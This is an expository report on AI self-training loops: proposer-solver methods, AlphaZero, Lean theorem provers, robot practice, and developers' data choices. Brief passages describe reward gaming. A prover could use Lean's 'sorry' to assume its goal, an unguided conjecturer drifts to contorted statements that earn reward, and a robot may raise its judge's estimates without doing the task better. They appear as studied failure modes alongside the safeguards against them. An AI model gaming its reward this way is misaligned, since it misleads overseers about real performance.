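In *GASP*, Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026) used human problems only to steer the proposer. They selected 146 competition programming problems that a 7-billion-parameter coding model never solved in 100 attempts, even after reinforcement learning on them. The proposer reads one of these problems and writes an easier, related one, then writes a harder version of the easier problem without seeing the original. For example, it turned a problem about moving through a grid of magnets into one about finding the largest open area in a maze,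 and then added diagonal connections to the maze. The solver trains only on the two new problems.

Jana and colleagues tested each model on 216 newer competition problems and counted how often at least one of 20 attempts succeeded. The rate was 29.7% for the starting model, 31.2% for an *Absolute Zero* model and 33.7% for GASP. Ordinary reinforcement learning on 601 human problems gave 33.1%. GASP's lead over *Absolute Zero* is uncertain, because the researchers averaged three GASP runs but had only one published *Absolute Zero* model to compare them with. They also chose the best version from each of their runs by its score on the same 216 problems.

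Across the three runs, GASP solved 11 of the 146 target problems at least once, while the *Absolute Zero* model solved none. Most solutions were fragile, and the solver often failed a problem it had solved at the previous point in training. Still, it never practised on the target problems, so it did not simply memorise their solutions.

### Fixed and growing pools

These experiments show that human text can improve a self-training loop, but not that the loop needs a continuing supply of it. R-Few reuses the same human sample throughout, so its fresh share f is 0 after the first round.

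SPICE also reused most of its material. It drew 128 passages at each of its 640 steps, which makes 81,920 draws from 20,000 documents, or about four per document. If the draws were random, about 28% of the documents drawn at step 200 had not been used before, and under 2% at step 640. Over the same period, the solver's success rate on questions from a fixed, earlier version of the proposer rose from 55% to 85%. This gain is on the kind of question the loop itself produces and doesn't measure general ability, but it suggests that a document can remain useful for several passes.

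SPADE came closer to having a steady supply. It wrote 24 new environments every four steps, or about 2,400 in 400 steps. It had 15,000 documents to choose from, so most of the documents it drew would not have been used before, unless many attempts failed the validity checks. Liu and colleagues did not test whether reusing a few hundred documents would have worked as well.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RemoteZero*, varied the supply of outside data, though with satellite images instead of documents. Their loop has no proposer, so the images and requests come from an existing dataset. One request is to find the best site to resettle earthquake victims. The model draws a box around its choice, and the model from the previous round judges whether the area inside fits the request. An outside model acts as judge only at the start. The loop also penalizes very large boxes.

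When Yao and colleagues used a fixed pool of requests, accuracy on the test images rose from 63.2% in the first round to 71.3% in the sixth. The last round added only 0.5 points on those images and 0.2 on a second set. In another experiment, they doubled the pool for each new version of the model, and later versions kept improving substantially. They conclude that the earlier plateau came mainly from the limited pool rather than from self-training itself.

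The later gains in this experiment may reflect the growing-pool model catching up with the fixed-pool model rather than getting past its plateau. Both pools came from the same dataset, so the early versions of the growing-pool model trained on only a small part of that dataset. A stronger test would train one copy of the model from round six on requests from outside the dataset and give a second copy the same amount of extra training on the old requests.

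### New knowledge or variety

Human text could improve a self-training loop by teaching the model things it didn't know, or by giving it a wider range of tasks to practise. If the text mainly supplies knowledge, the loop would need new documents regularly, because a document is of little further use once the model has learned its contents. If the text mainly supplies variety, an old corpus might be enough for a long time, and a method that needs no text might replace it.

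Much of the evidence fits the idea that outside text helps by adding variety. SPICE and SPADE both took text from DCLM, a collection of web pages assembled for pre-training. The Qwen models may well have been trained on many of the same pages before self-play began. Introducing such a page during self-play could still lead a model to generate a question that it would not otherwise have generated.

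Other ways of widening the range of tasks had effects of similar size. R-Diverse, which keeps a memory of past questions, finished 3.5 points above R-Zero's best score on the 4-billion-parameter model. R-Few with 5% human data finished 2.5 points above R-Zero at that size, although on a different set of tests. SPADE's instructions to the proposer list six skills to exercise, such as spatial reasoning and logical deduction. When Liu and colleagues cut the list to two, the score fell from 58.3 to 53.7, nearly as large a drop as when they removed the documents. A list of skills contains hardly any knowledge, so its effect must come from widening the range of tasks.

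Adding human text doesn't guarantee varied problems, however. GASP rejects any new problem that is too similar to an earlier one. Without this filter, some runs became repetitive despite the 146 human targets, and results differed much more between runs.

The main evidence that human text helps by supplying knowledge is that documents and questions improved the model most in their own subject. Learning new facts would produce this pattern, but so would practising the subject without learning any. Knowledge must matter for some tasks, such as answering questions about recent events.

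Besides adding knowledge and variety, the text may also help by supplying the answers, as it does in SPICE, or by showing the proposer which kinds of problem matter, as it does in the code experiments. These roles don't necessarily require much text, since 50 reference bugs were enough to produce an improvement.

The experiments are too small to settle the question. The models had 3 to 30 billion parameters, and most belonged to the Qwen family. Training lasted from about 50 iterations in GASP to 640 steps in SPICE. R-Few, SPICE and SPADE give a single score for each version of their method, so it is hard to tell how much of a three-point difference is luck. GASP and *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which tries to increase variety without human text, report averages over three runs. Choi and colleagues reported 29.1% for plain self-play in one comparison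 and 20.9% in another, which shows the danger of relying on single scores.

A better experiment would start with a model whose pre-training data is public, such as OLMo-2, so that researchers could check what it had already read. They would run the same loop with four different inputs:

- pages from the model's own pre-training data
- pages on the same subjects, written after that data was collected
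- only the topic headings of those newer pages
- no text at all

Every version would need the same number of tasks, the same difficulty filter and the same outside verifier, so that the pages could not also be used as an answer key. The researchers would then test each model on facts from the newer pages and on reasoning problems that don't depend on those pages, and repeat every run several times.

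If headings improved reasoning as much as full pages did, the text would mainly be adding variety. If full pages did better than headings, but old pages did as well as new ones, the loop would be making better use of material the model had already seen. Only a clear advantage for the newer pages would suggest that the gains came from new knowledge. To find out whether the loop needs a continuing supply of new text, the researchers would have to run each version until it stopped improving, then give one copy new pages and train another further on the old ones.

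## Game simulators, proof checkers and robots

Self-training has produced some of its longest-lasting gains in board games and formal mathematics, where a program can judge the result exactly. Robots can also improve through practice, but they need some other way to judge their attempts. These systems also differ in how much they draw on outside rules, problems, human examples and verdicts.

### Board games

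For the first AlphaGo, DeepMind trained one network to predict the moves of human experts, improved it through self-play, and trained a second network to predict who would win. This version beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and a later one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in 2016.

Human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). DeepMind therefore used no human games to train AlphaGo Zero, the next version of AlphaGo. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) describes how it started from random weights and learned only from the rules and its own games.

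For any position, AlphaGo Zero's network gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. Before each move, a search runs 1,600 simulations of what could follow from the promising moves. Suppose the network gives move A the highest probability, but the search finds a strong reply to A and tries move B in most of its simulations. The program will probably play B, and training will raise the probability the network gives B in similar positions. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, and training adjusts the network's estimates for the game's positions towards that result.

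The search finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and a better network makes the next search stronger. When Song and colleagues trained language models on the models' own judgements, the benefit almost disappeared within two or three rounds. In AlphaGo Zero, search still gave a large benefit after 40 days. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, compared with 3,055 for the network without search. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games.

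After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but also used human games and hand-designed features. Silver and colleagues also trained AlphaGo Zero's network architecture to predict human moves. That player was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours of training.

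In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues then applied nearly the same method to three games, training a separate copy of their new program, AlphaZero, for each. The table shows AlphaZero's results in 100-game matches against leading programs.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
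| Shogi (Japanese chess) | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, three-day version | 60 | – | 40 |

AlphaZero trained on games it generated itself instead of human examples, which took a lot of computation. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips during that time just to generate games.

Games are unusually well suited to this kind of loop. Their rules are exact, so a simulated game of chess is the same as a real one. The rules also determine who wins, and winning is the whole aim, so a program can't score well by doing something useless. New positions are practically unlimited. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ and shogi about 10⁷¹, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026).

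In self-play, the opponent also improves with the player. A beginner who played only champions would lose every game and learn little from the results. A program that plays itself wins about half of the decisive games at every level, so the results stay informative. It doesn't need a proposer to invent suitable tasks, because every game can start from the same position and the games get harder as the opponent improves.

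### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematics also has exact rules, and a proof checker can apply them mechanically. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematical statement is a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof is an object of that type. For example, a proof of "if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true" is a function that takes a pair, made up of a proof of P and a proof of Q, and returns the two in reverse order. Lean's core, the kernel, checks that the function returns the required type of object, and would reject a function that returned the pair in its original order.

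People usually build such proofs with tactics, small programs that each carry out a step. One tactic might split the goal "P and Q" into two goals, P and Q. After each tactic, Lean displays what remains to be proved. An AI prover can use this display to choose one tactic at a time, or it can write a whole proof and submit it for checking.

A prover that learns from rewards might assume what it is supposed to prove. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a user leave a gap in an unfinished proof. DeepMind's prover AlphaProof therefore rejects any step that uses "sorry", and a final check confirms that the finished proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

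Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* that mathematics, unlike Go, has no single starting position from which self-play can reach everything else. A prover therefore needs a varied supply of statements to work on.

### AlphaProof

AlphaProof combines a 3-billion-parameter network with a search modelled on AlphaZero's. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people wrote in Lean.

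For practice problems, DeepMind collected about 1 million problems written by people in ordinary language. A specially trained version of its Gemini 1.5 Pro language model translated them into 80 million Lean statements, about 80 for each original. Experts had translated roughly 2,500 problems by hand to start training the translator. The automatic translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the prover's main training.

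In the main loop, AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove one statement at a time. It chose new statements and those with mixed results from earlier attempts more often, and it allowed more search after failures. Successful proofs and disproofs made up 90% of each training batch, and the other 10% came from the same human-written Mathlib proofs as before. DeepMind retranslated the human problems as its translator improved, but the loop did not depend on new ones, so f was essentially 0.

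AlphaProof settled a steadily rising share of its training statements, and its score on competition problems outside its training data rose steadily too. Hubert and colleagues did not vary the number of human problems in the main loop, so their results don't indicate how many AlphaProof needed.

AlphaProof can also train on variants of a single test problem. Gemini writes these variants, which include simpler cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, using prompts with examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants. Further rounds build on promising variants until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the prover then trains on the variants and the original problem, and Lean checks every proof. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the Putnam, an American undergraduate competition.

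| Method and average computing per problem | IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The last row used 1,000 times as much computing as the longest search, so the variants may not account for all of the improvement. Search alone gained about four points for every tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, 500 TPU-days of search would have solved about 56% of the IMO problems and 53% of the Putnam problems. The gains from search might have slowed before then, but measuring the benefit of the variants would require a comparison at equal computing.

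At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems after training for two to three days on variants of each one. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth, and together they scored 28 of 42 points, equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof could not attempt the geometry problem because a proof checker can check only what its users can express in its language, and Mathlib lacked many of the concepts needed to state such problems.

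### Provers that invent conjectures

A fixed set of problems may leave a prover with nothing useful to practise. *Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) gives the example of a prover that trains on 100 manageable theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Once it had proved the 100 theorems, the prover would stop improving, because no small improvement would bring it noticeably closer to proving the conjecture, and it would need intermediate conjectures to make progress.

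In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) measured how severe this shortage can be. At one point in training, a model had proved about 11% of LeanWorkbook, a collection of human-written problems translated into Lean. When it tried the remaining problems, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts, or about one in 19,000, produced a proof it could train on.

In their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), one model both writes conjectures and tries to prove them. It first learns both roles from human-written proof libraries such as Mathlib. To write a conjecture, it receives a theorem it has already proved and a lemma, an earlier result, from the proof. The conjecturer then trains on its own conjectures that meet several conditions:

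- The prover succeeds at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
- The successful proof uses the given lemma.
- The conjecture passes a filter for elegance.

The prover divides its effort equally between these conjectures and the unproved human statements. It proved at least 47% of the conjectures, so it had many more successes to learn from. After about 241 million proof attempts, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system. The two systems differed in other ways, but in an experiment with Isabelle, another proof checker, STP improved faster than a prover trained on the human statements alone.

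Dong and Ma wanted a method that could improve indefinitely without more data. Their loop, STP, needed no new human-written problems as it ran, but *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics, even when the starting theorems are varied.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied longer runs. It used 3,323 translated human-written problems and DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a 7-billion-parameter model already proficient in Lean. For each unsolved problem, the conjecturer wrote a simpler related one, and the solver tried each problem eight times.

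When the conjecturer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, its conjectures became long and contorted. Their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length, and more than 80% of the conjectures eventually had the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the human problems. Such a statement is true if any part of it is, but the solver has to find a part that is true, which may be why these conjectures were hard enough to earn a reward. The solver proved more of these conjectures than of those produced by the full method, but it solved fewer of the human problems.

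The researchers therefore added a Guide, a copy of the starting model that scores how clear each conjecture is and how closely it relates to its target. If the solver succeeds on a share s of its attempts, the reward before rescaling is

reward = (1 − s) × Guide score

A conjecture's reward is zero if the solver never succeeds or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% in its batch. Otherwise, the reward is the solver's failure rate multiplied by the Guide score. For example, if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts and the Guide score is 0.8, the reward is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

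With the Guide, the conjectures stayed close to the human problems in length and form. The solver was still solving new target problems after 200 rounds, far longer than most self-play experiments last. By then it had solved more of them than a 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 could solve with four attempts at each. The guided loop also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 problems left unsolved by ordinary reinforcement learning on the human problems alone.

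A problem stays counted as solved after one success, so this total can't fall even if the model gets worse. However, the solver's success rate in eight fresh attempts at each problem also rose steadily. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the total and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. Their formula assumes that progress levels off, so the fit estimates only the height of the ceiling, not whether there is one. The 1.6-point gap between the two ceilings is only slightly larger than the 1.1 points by which the ceiling moved when they removed part of the data. The Guide clearly made the loop better throughout the run, but it may not have changed the eventual limit much.

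They also tried keeping the conjecturer fixed, as AlphaProof does with Gemini, which writes its problem variants. The solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the conjecturer wrote and had less useful practice left. When the conjecturer adapted but did not see the unsolved human problems, it wrote plenty of difficult problems, but the solver did no better on those human problems than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An old set of human problems can therefore remain useful as targets for hundreds of rounds.

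The solver's training can also stop the conjecturer from learning. When the solver was trained with one common reinforcement learning method, it became so predictable that it solved most problems either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, and the full method then did no better than the same reinforcement learning method without conjectures.

### Human mathematics in newer provers

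Even when a system needs no new problems during training, it still needs human mathematics beforehand. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its 32-billion-parameter system ranked first on three of the five Lean proving tests in its comparison. Before self-training began, the system trained on a 65-billion-token mixture of about 40% mathematics, 30% formal Lean, 20% code and 10% long worked reasoning, according to its documentation on FriendliAI's page *OProver 32B*. Some of that text may be synthetic, so 65 billion tokens is an upper limit on the human contribution at this stage, which excludes the underlying model's original pre-training.

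In each later round, OProver tries to prove a pool of theorems. It can look up earlier verified proofs and use Lean's error messages to revise failed attempts. It then trains on its repairs and on hard problems that it sometimes solves. An error message helps more than a bare rejection because it can show which step failed.

The closest counterpart to AlphaZero in mathematics is Minimo, a smaller system by Gabriel Poesia and others that starts from axioms without pre-training. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026), Minimo restricts what the model can write so that every conjecture is well formed, and uses search to find proofs. Dong and Ma note that it ran for only five rounds in a simplified setting with a finite choice of proof steps. Minimo shows that a system can learn to prove theorems without human proofs, but not that such a loop could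 reach the level of provers that start with human mathematics.

### Robots that practise

A robot has no equivalent of Lean to confirm that it has completed a task. In *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025) used the robot's own model to estimate the robot's progress. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model, already pre-trained on images and text, on demonstrations by people controlling robots. It learned to imitate the actions and to predict how many steps remained in the task.

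The robot then practised. Its reward for each action was the fall in the predicted number of remaining steps:

reward = predicted steps before − predicted steps after

If the estimate fell from 40 to 37, the action received a reward of 3. If the robot dropped a peg and the estimate rose from 12 to 30, the reward was −18. A frozen copy of the model made these estimates, so the robot couldn't raise its reward by changing the model that produced them.

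In a simulated block-pushing task, a model trained on a tenth of the available demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Adding practice that took 10% more robot time raised this to 75%. Training on eight times as many demonstrations, without practice, raised it from 45% to only 60%. Practice probably helped so much because the robot learned from the consequences of its own mistakes, and human demonstrations may seldom include such mistakes.

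On real robots, about 20 hours of practice raised the success rate from roughly 63% to 87%. One person could supervise several robots, mainly returning fallen blocks and occasionally rearranging the table. In another test, the robots had to push a toy banana, though the demonstrations showed only blocks. Their success rate rose from 63% to 85% in eight hours. They learned to push the banana from its middle or its tips, which kept it from spinning.

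Unlike the game and proof loops, practice on a real robot brings in fresh data. The camera images depend on how physical objects moved, so f is above 0 even if no person provides another demonstration. In simulation, the program determines what happens, so f is 0 by the same convention as for a code executor.

The robot experiments also depended heavily on earlier human data. When Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the judge with one that had no pre-training, practice helped little if there were few demonstrations. They also found that practising beyond the point of best performance could make the robot worse. The judge estimates progress from human demonstrations, and a robot may eventually learn to raise the judge's estimates in ways that don't help with the task.

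### Errors in a simulator

A simulator can generate practice much more cheaply than a real robot, but the robot learns the simulator's physics. Suppose it has to flick a block so that it slides 20 cm. The distance depends on the launch speed v, gravity g and the friction coefficient μ:

distance = v² / (2μg)

If the simulator uses a friction coefficient of 0.4 but the real value is 0.5, a flick that sends the simulated block 20 cm will send the real one only 16 cm. More simulated practice will make the robot's flicks more consistent, but the real block will still stop 4 cm short. The simulator has the same effect as the biased verifier in Yi and colleagues' analysis.

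Reinforcement learning can also favor strategies because the simulator overestimates how well they work. Suppose 100 strategies each succeed half the time on a real robot, and the simulator's estimate of each success rate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best-looking strategy will appear to succeed about 75% of the time, but its real success rate will still be 50%.

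Fresh data can correct such errors, and the amount needed depends on what is wrong. Measuring how an object slides a few times could be enough to correct one friction coefficient, and the robot could then return to simulated practice. A simulator that misrepresents how cloth folds or how people react might need much more real data, because no single measurement would fix it.

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested such differences in the opposite direction, from the real world to a simulator. A model trained on real-world block-pushing demonstrations succeeded only about 22% of the time in the simulator, although similar models succeeded about 63% of the time on real robots. Practice in the simulator raised the rate to 59% and took only 3% as many episodes as the full set of simulator demonstrations contains. The researchers expect practice on real robots to correct a model trained in simulation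 just as well, but they did not test this.

### What a checker leaves open

The next table lists what each system took from outside.

| System | Source of tasks | Human examples | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Starting position | Expert games | Rules of Go |
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Starting position | None | Rules of the game |
| AlphaProof | 1 million human problems, in translation | Code, mathematical text and Mathlib proofs | Lean |
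| STP | Translated human problems and its own conjectures | Pre-training text and proof libraries | Lean or Isabelle |
| Guided self-play | 3,323 translated human problems and its own variants | The starting model's training data | Lean, plus the Guide's scores |
| Real robots | Tasks chosen by researchers | Web images and text, and demonstrations | The model's estimate of progress |

Only the robots received fresh data as a regular part of training. The game and proof systems improved for a long time on old human data or none, but an outside program checked their results throughout. Every system in the table except the games also relied on people to choose at least some of the tasks.

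A valid proof may prove the wrong statement if the problem was mistranslated. AlphaProof's translator produced a faithful Lean statement on its first try for 60% of a sample of IMO problems and 64% of a sample of Putnam problems. During training, a mistranslation is often harmless, because the prover can still learn from proving or disproving it. But a mathematician who wanted the original problem solved would still not have a solution. Bailey and colleagues sampled 5,000 translated problems and discarded 1,677 that GPT-5 mini judged impossible to prove because of translation errors.

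Contradictory assumptions are another danger, because any conclusion follows from them. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime greater than 2 equals 7, since no such prime exists. Hubert and colleagues had to correct miniF2F, a standard test of AI provers, before using it, because they found that some of its statements had contradictory assumptions and others were false.

A checker also does not determine whether a theorem is worth proving. The contorted conjectures in the unguided loop had valid proofs, but practising on them helped little in solving the human problems. Hubert and colleagues call mathematical taste an open research question. They note that research mathematics also requires new concepts, while competition problems use a fixed set.

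In most other fields, it is hard even to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Bailey and colleagues point out that their conjecturer only has to write a statement, because Lean can check any proof of it. A conjecturer for robots would also have to provide a simulated environment and a way to score success, and either could be wrong. The researchers suggest that checking may not need to be perfect, since people learn from problems they set themselves even though they make mistakes checking their answers. The robots also improved with imperfect checks, but too much practice could make them worse, so someone still had to measure their real success rate and decide when to stop.

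## What developers' data choices show

AI companies train the largest models and pay for their own data, so their choices show what they expect to work, but not which data their models needed.

### What goes into a training mix

Microsoft published an unusually detailed breakdown of the training data for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, in *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024). Synthetic text made up 40% of the pre-training tokens, and web pages that a model had rewritten made up another 15%. The rest was 15% ordinary web pages, 20% code (some of it synthetic), and 10% books, academic papers and similar sources.

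A rewritten page keeps most of the information in the human original. Microsoft also used passages of human text as the starting point for much of the 40%, and AlphaProof's Lean statements were translations of problems written by humans.

Microsoft's Phi-4 went through its synthetic text about 14 times in training and its ordinary web text only 1.2 times. Microsoft evidently preferred repeating synthetic text to adding more web pages. The main teacher model was OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than Phi-4 itself. Phi-4 outperformed GPT-4 on some science and maths questions, so a model can surpass its teacher in some areas, but the data mix doesn't show what Phi-4 could have learned from its own output.

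Developers can also get more out of human text by choosing it better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. At their largest compute budget, the newer text cut the compute needed to reach the same test score by a factor of 12, while the newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7.

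Most of the gain probably came from better text rather than more of it. The 2019 collection has only about 9 billion tokens, far fewer than later ones, but by a common rule of thumb (20 tokens per parameter), a training run of this size would need only about 6 billion. To find better text, the makers of newer collections have, for example, trained a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model.

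Patel and Han warn that this may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. Strict filtering also leaves so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger, lower-quality collection. They consider it obvious that the leading companies use synthetic data widely, but did not test how well it extends a human corpus.

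### How much human text is left

In 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens. They estimated the number of web pages and the text on each, then adjusted for quality and for how many times a model can usefully be trained on the same text. If training sets kept growing at the same rate, the largest would match the stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

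Patel and Han write that today's largest models can take in "hundreds of trillions of tokens." That is about the size of the estimated stock, although such totals can include repeated and synthetic text. They say the main source of pre-training progress will stall if synthetic data turns out to be of limited use, because sorting a fixed collection can only help so much. They add that they have no particular reason to expect this.

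New web pages keep appearing, but AI models write many of them. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI-text detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl and reported in 2025 that about half of the newest ones were mainly AI-written. The figure covers articles, not all web pages, and its accuracy depends on the detector.

### What a detector can do

In *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) trained a detector on human text from ten kinds of source and on the output of 27 language models. Given one human passage and one generated passage, the detector rated the generated one as more likely to be machine-written 98.6% of the time. This fell to 94.3% on text from four sources and from GPT-4 that were not in its training data. It correctly classified 86% of these new passages as human or generated.

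That may not be enough if generated text dominates. Suppose the detector misclassifies 14% of human-written text and 14% of generated text. If half of new pages are human-written, 86% of the pages it accepts will be human-written. If only a tenth are, the figure falls to 41%.

Drayson and colleagues did not use the detector to throw text out. They drew training passages at random, and gave each one a weight proportional to

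(1 − q)ᵇ

where q is the estimated probability that a machine wrote the passage, and b, which is at least 1, controls how strongly the draw favours human text. With b = 2, a passage with q = 0.2 is 64 times as likely to be drawn as one with q = 0.9.

They tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, on Wikipedia text. In the main test, each round's pool combined the same original human passages with an equal number generated by the latest model, so the fresh share f was 0. Models trained on the whole pool got steadily worse over nine rounds, while models trained on the weighted draw did not. Across the mixtures they tried, the weighted draw left the final model's perplexity 1.5% to 26% lower.

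In the main test, the weighted draw did better than a perfect detector that removed every generated passage. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable. But the weighted draw contained one and a half times as many passages as the pool, or about three times as many as the human half alone, so the extra training may explain some of the advantage.

In theory, knowing which items are real greatly helps a training loop that accumulates data, so a developer with a good detector could make much better use of a web that mixes human and model writing. But the detector only estimates who wrote a page, not whether the page contains new information. A person may have copied it from an old source, and a model may have accurately summarized a new experiment.

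### Paying for experts and environments

Companies also pay people to produce data that the web lacks. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had taken in more than $1 billion in 2024. In September 2025, The Information reported that leaders at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had discussed spending over $1 billion on reinforcement learning environments in the following year. Both figures are old for this industry.

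An environment, like those SPADE's proposer writes, might contain a copy of an online shop, a request to return a damaged lamp, and a check that the right refund went through. Another might contain a large program with a bug and tests that a repair must pass.

An environment therefore serves both purposes of outside input. The shop and the request give the model something to practise on, and the check shows whether it succeeded. The check works for any number of attempts, but once the model returns the lamp correctly every time, it has nothing more to learn from that task. A developer can then buy another environment or have a model write one.

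A developer who buys an environment is investing in self-training, since the model will learn from its own attempts. The purchase also suggests that the developer doesn't expect the model to create equally good tasks and checks by itself at a lower cost.

### OpenAI's record of pre-training loss

Developers seldom publish measurements that span several generations of models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which the company had held out of training. Pachocki describes pre-training as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, from a very large body of data, and argues that progress in pre-training is key to understanding advances in AI.

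Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the record for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that a model assigns to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

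Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the increase in speed is about sevenfold on this fit and between four- and tenfold on others. Anthropic published its own curve in December. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their loss levels can't be compared.

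A lower loss can come from new human text, synthetic text, a larger model or a better training method, so the acceleration doesn't show whether developers are running out of useful data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the record as evidence that pre-training has not levelled off, but notes that the chart doesn't show how much compute each model used. Raschka also mentions the amount of code in the training mix as one thing developers can still adjust.

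A rival explanation involves no new source of data. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had also reportedly failed to scale up pre-training during those two years. Once it solved its technical problems, it could have applied the backlog of research and the unused compute together. gw presents this as the default explanation that alternatives must improve on, not as an established fact.

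The measurement has weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the set of held-out code is small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. Toby Ord has suggested that the sudden bend could be an artefact. Newer models also train on more code, so a code test might make them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that this matters little among open-weight models, which anyone can download, since those that predicted code well also tended to predict web text well.

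OpenAI's curve and METR's analysis of it don't show where the training data came from, whether a self-training loop produced the gains, or how much fresh data such a loop used.

### Gains that the loss doesn't record

The flat part of the curve may be more informative than the steep part, because OpenAI's models became far more capable in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their loss changed little. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a later model that reasons at length before answering. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on capability and o3 scored 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning.

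Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pre-training loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A model can therefore learn a great deal from its own attempts without changing this measure. It also seems possible for loss to improve faster without a matching acceleration in capability. Techkoll reports that two broad capability measures show no acceleration like the one in OpenAI's loss, and that METR researchers think differences in how well models use long outputs may explain this.

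Ivanov used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to estimate the size of the gains outside pre-training. Ivanov used a simple formula to predict each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, from the model's release date and its base model's loss. Among models with the same base-model loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement (between 35% and 75%) did not depend on better prediction of text.

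These gains are the best evidence from developers that a model can improve a lot without a better base model. They don't show that it can improve without outside data, because post-training can include problems written by experts, purchased environments and answers copied from a stronger model. Ivanov's formula counts any gains from these sources in the same 6.9 points.

### Necessary, or just cheaper?

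Developers may buy outside data because their self-training loops stall without it, or because it costs less than getting the same improvement from self-training.

A company may buy outside data because it is cheaper than more self-training, even if it could manage without the data. Suppose $10 million of expert-written problems would raise a model's score by two points, and more self-training would do the same for $30 million in compute. A sensible company would buy the problems, but it would switch to self-training if their price rose to $40 million. If self-training could no longer improve the model, no amount of extra compute would replace the problems. The public figures show roughly what companies spend on outside data, but not what the alternative would cost.

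The evidence from developers weakens the strongest version of the first explanation, that every gain requires more human text. Microsoft relied on synthetic text while it still had unused web pages, and OpenAI's models improved greatly while their pre-training loss barely changed. Human data could still be attractive to a company whose loops work well, because Patel and Han's results show large savings from better selection of existing pages.

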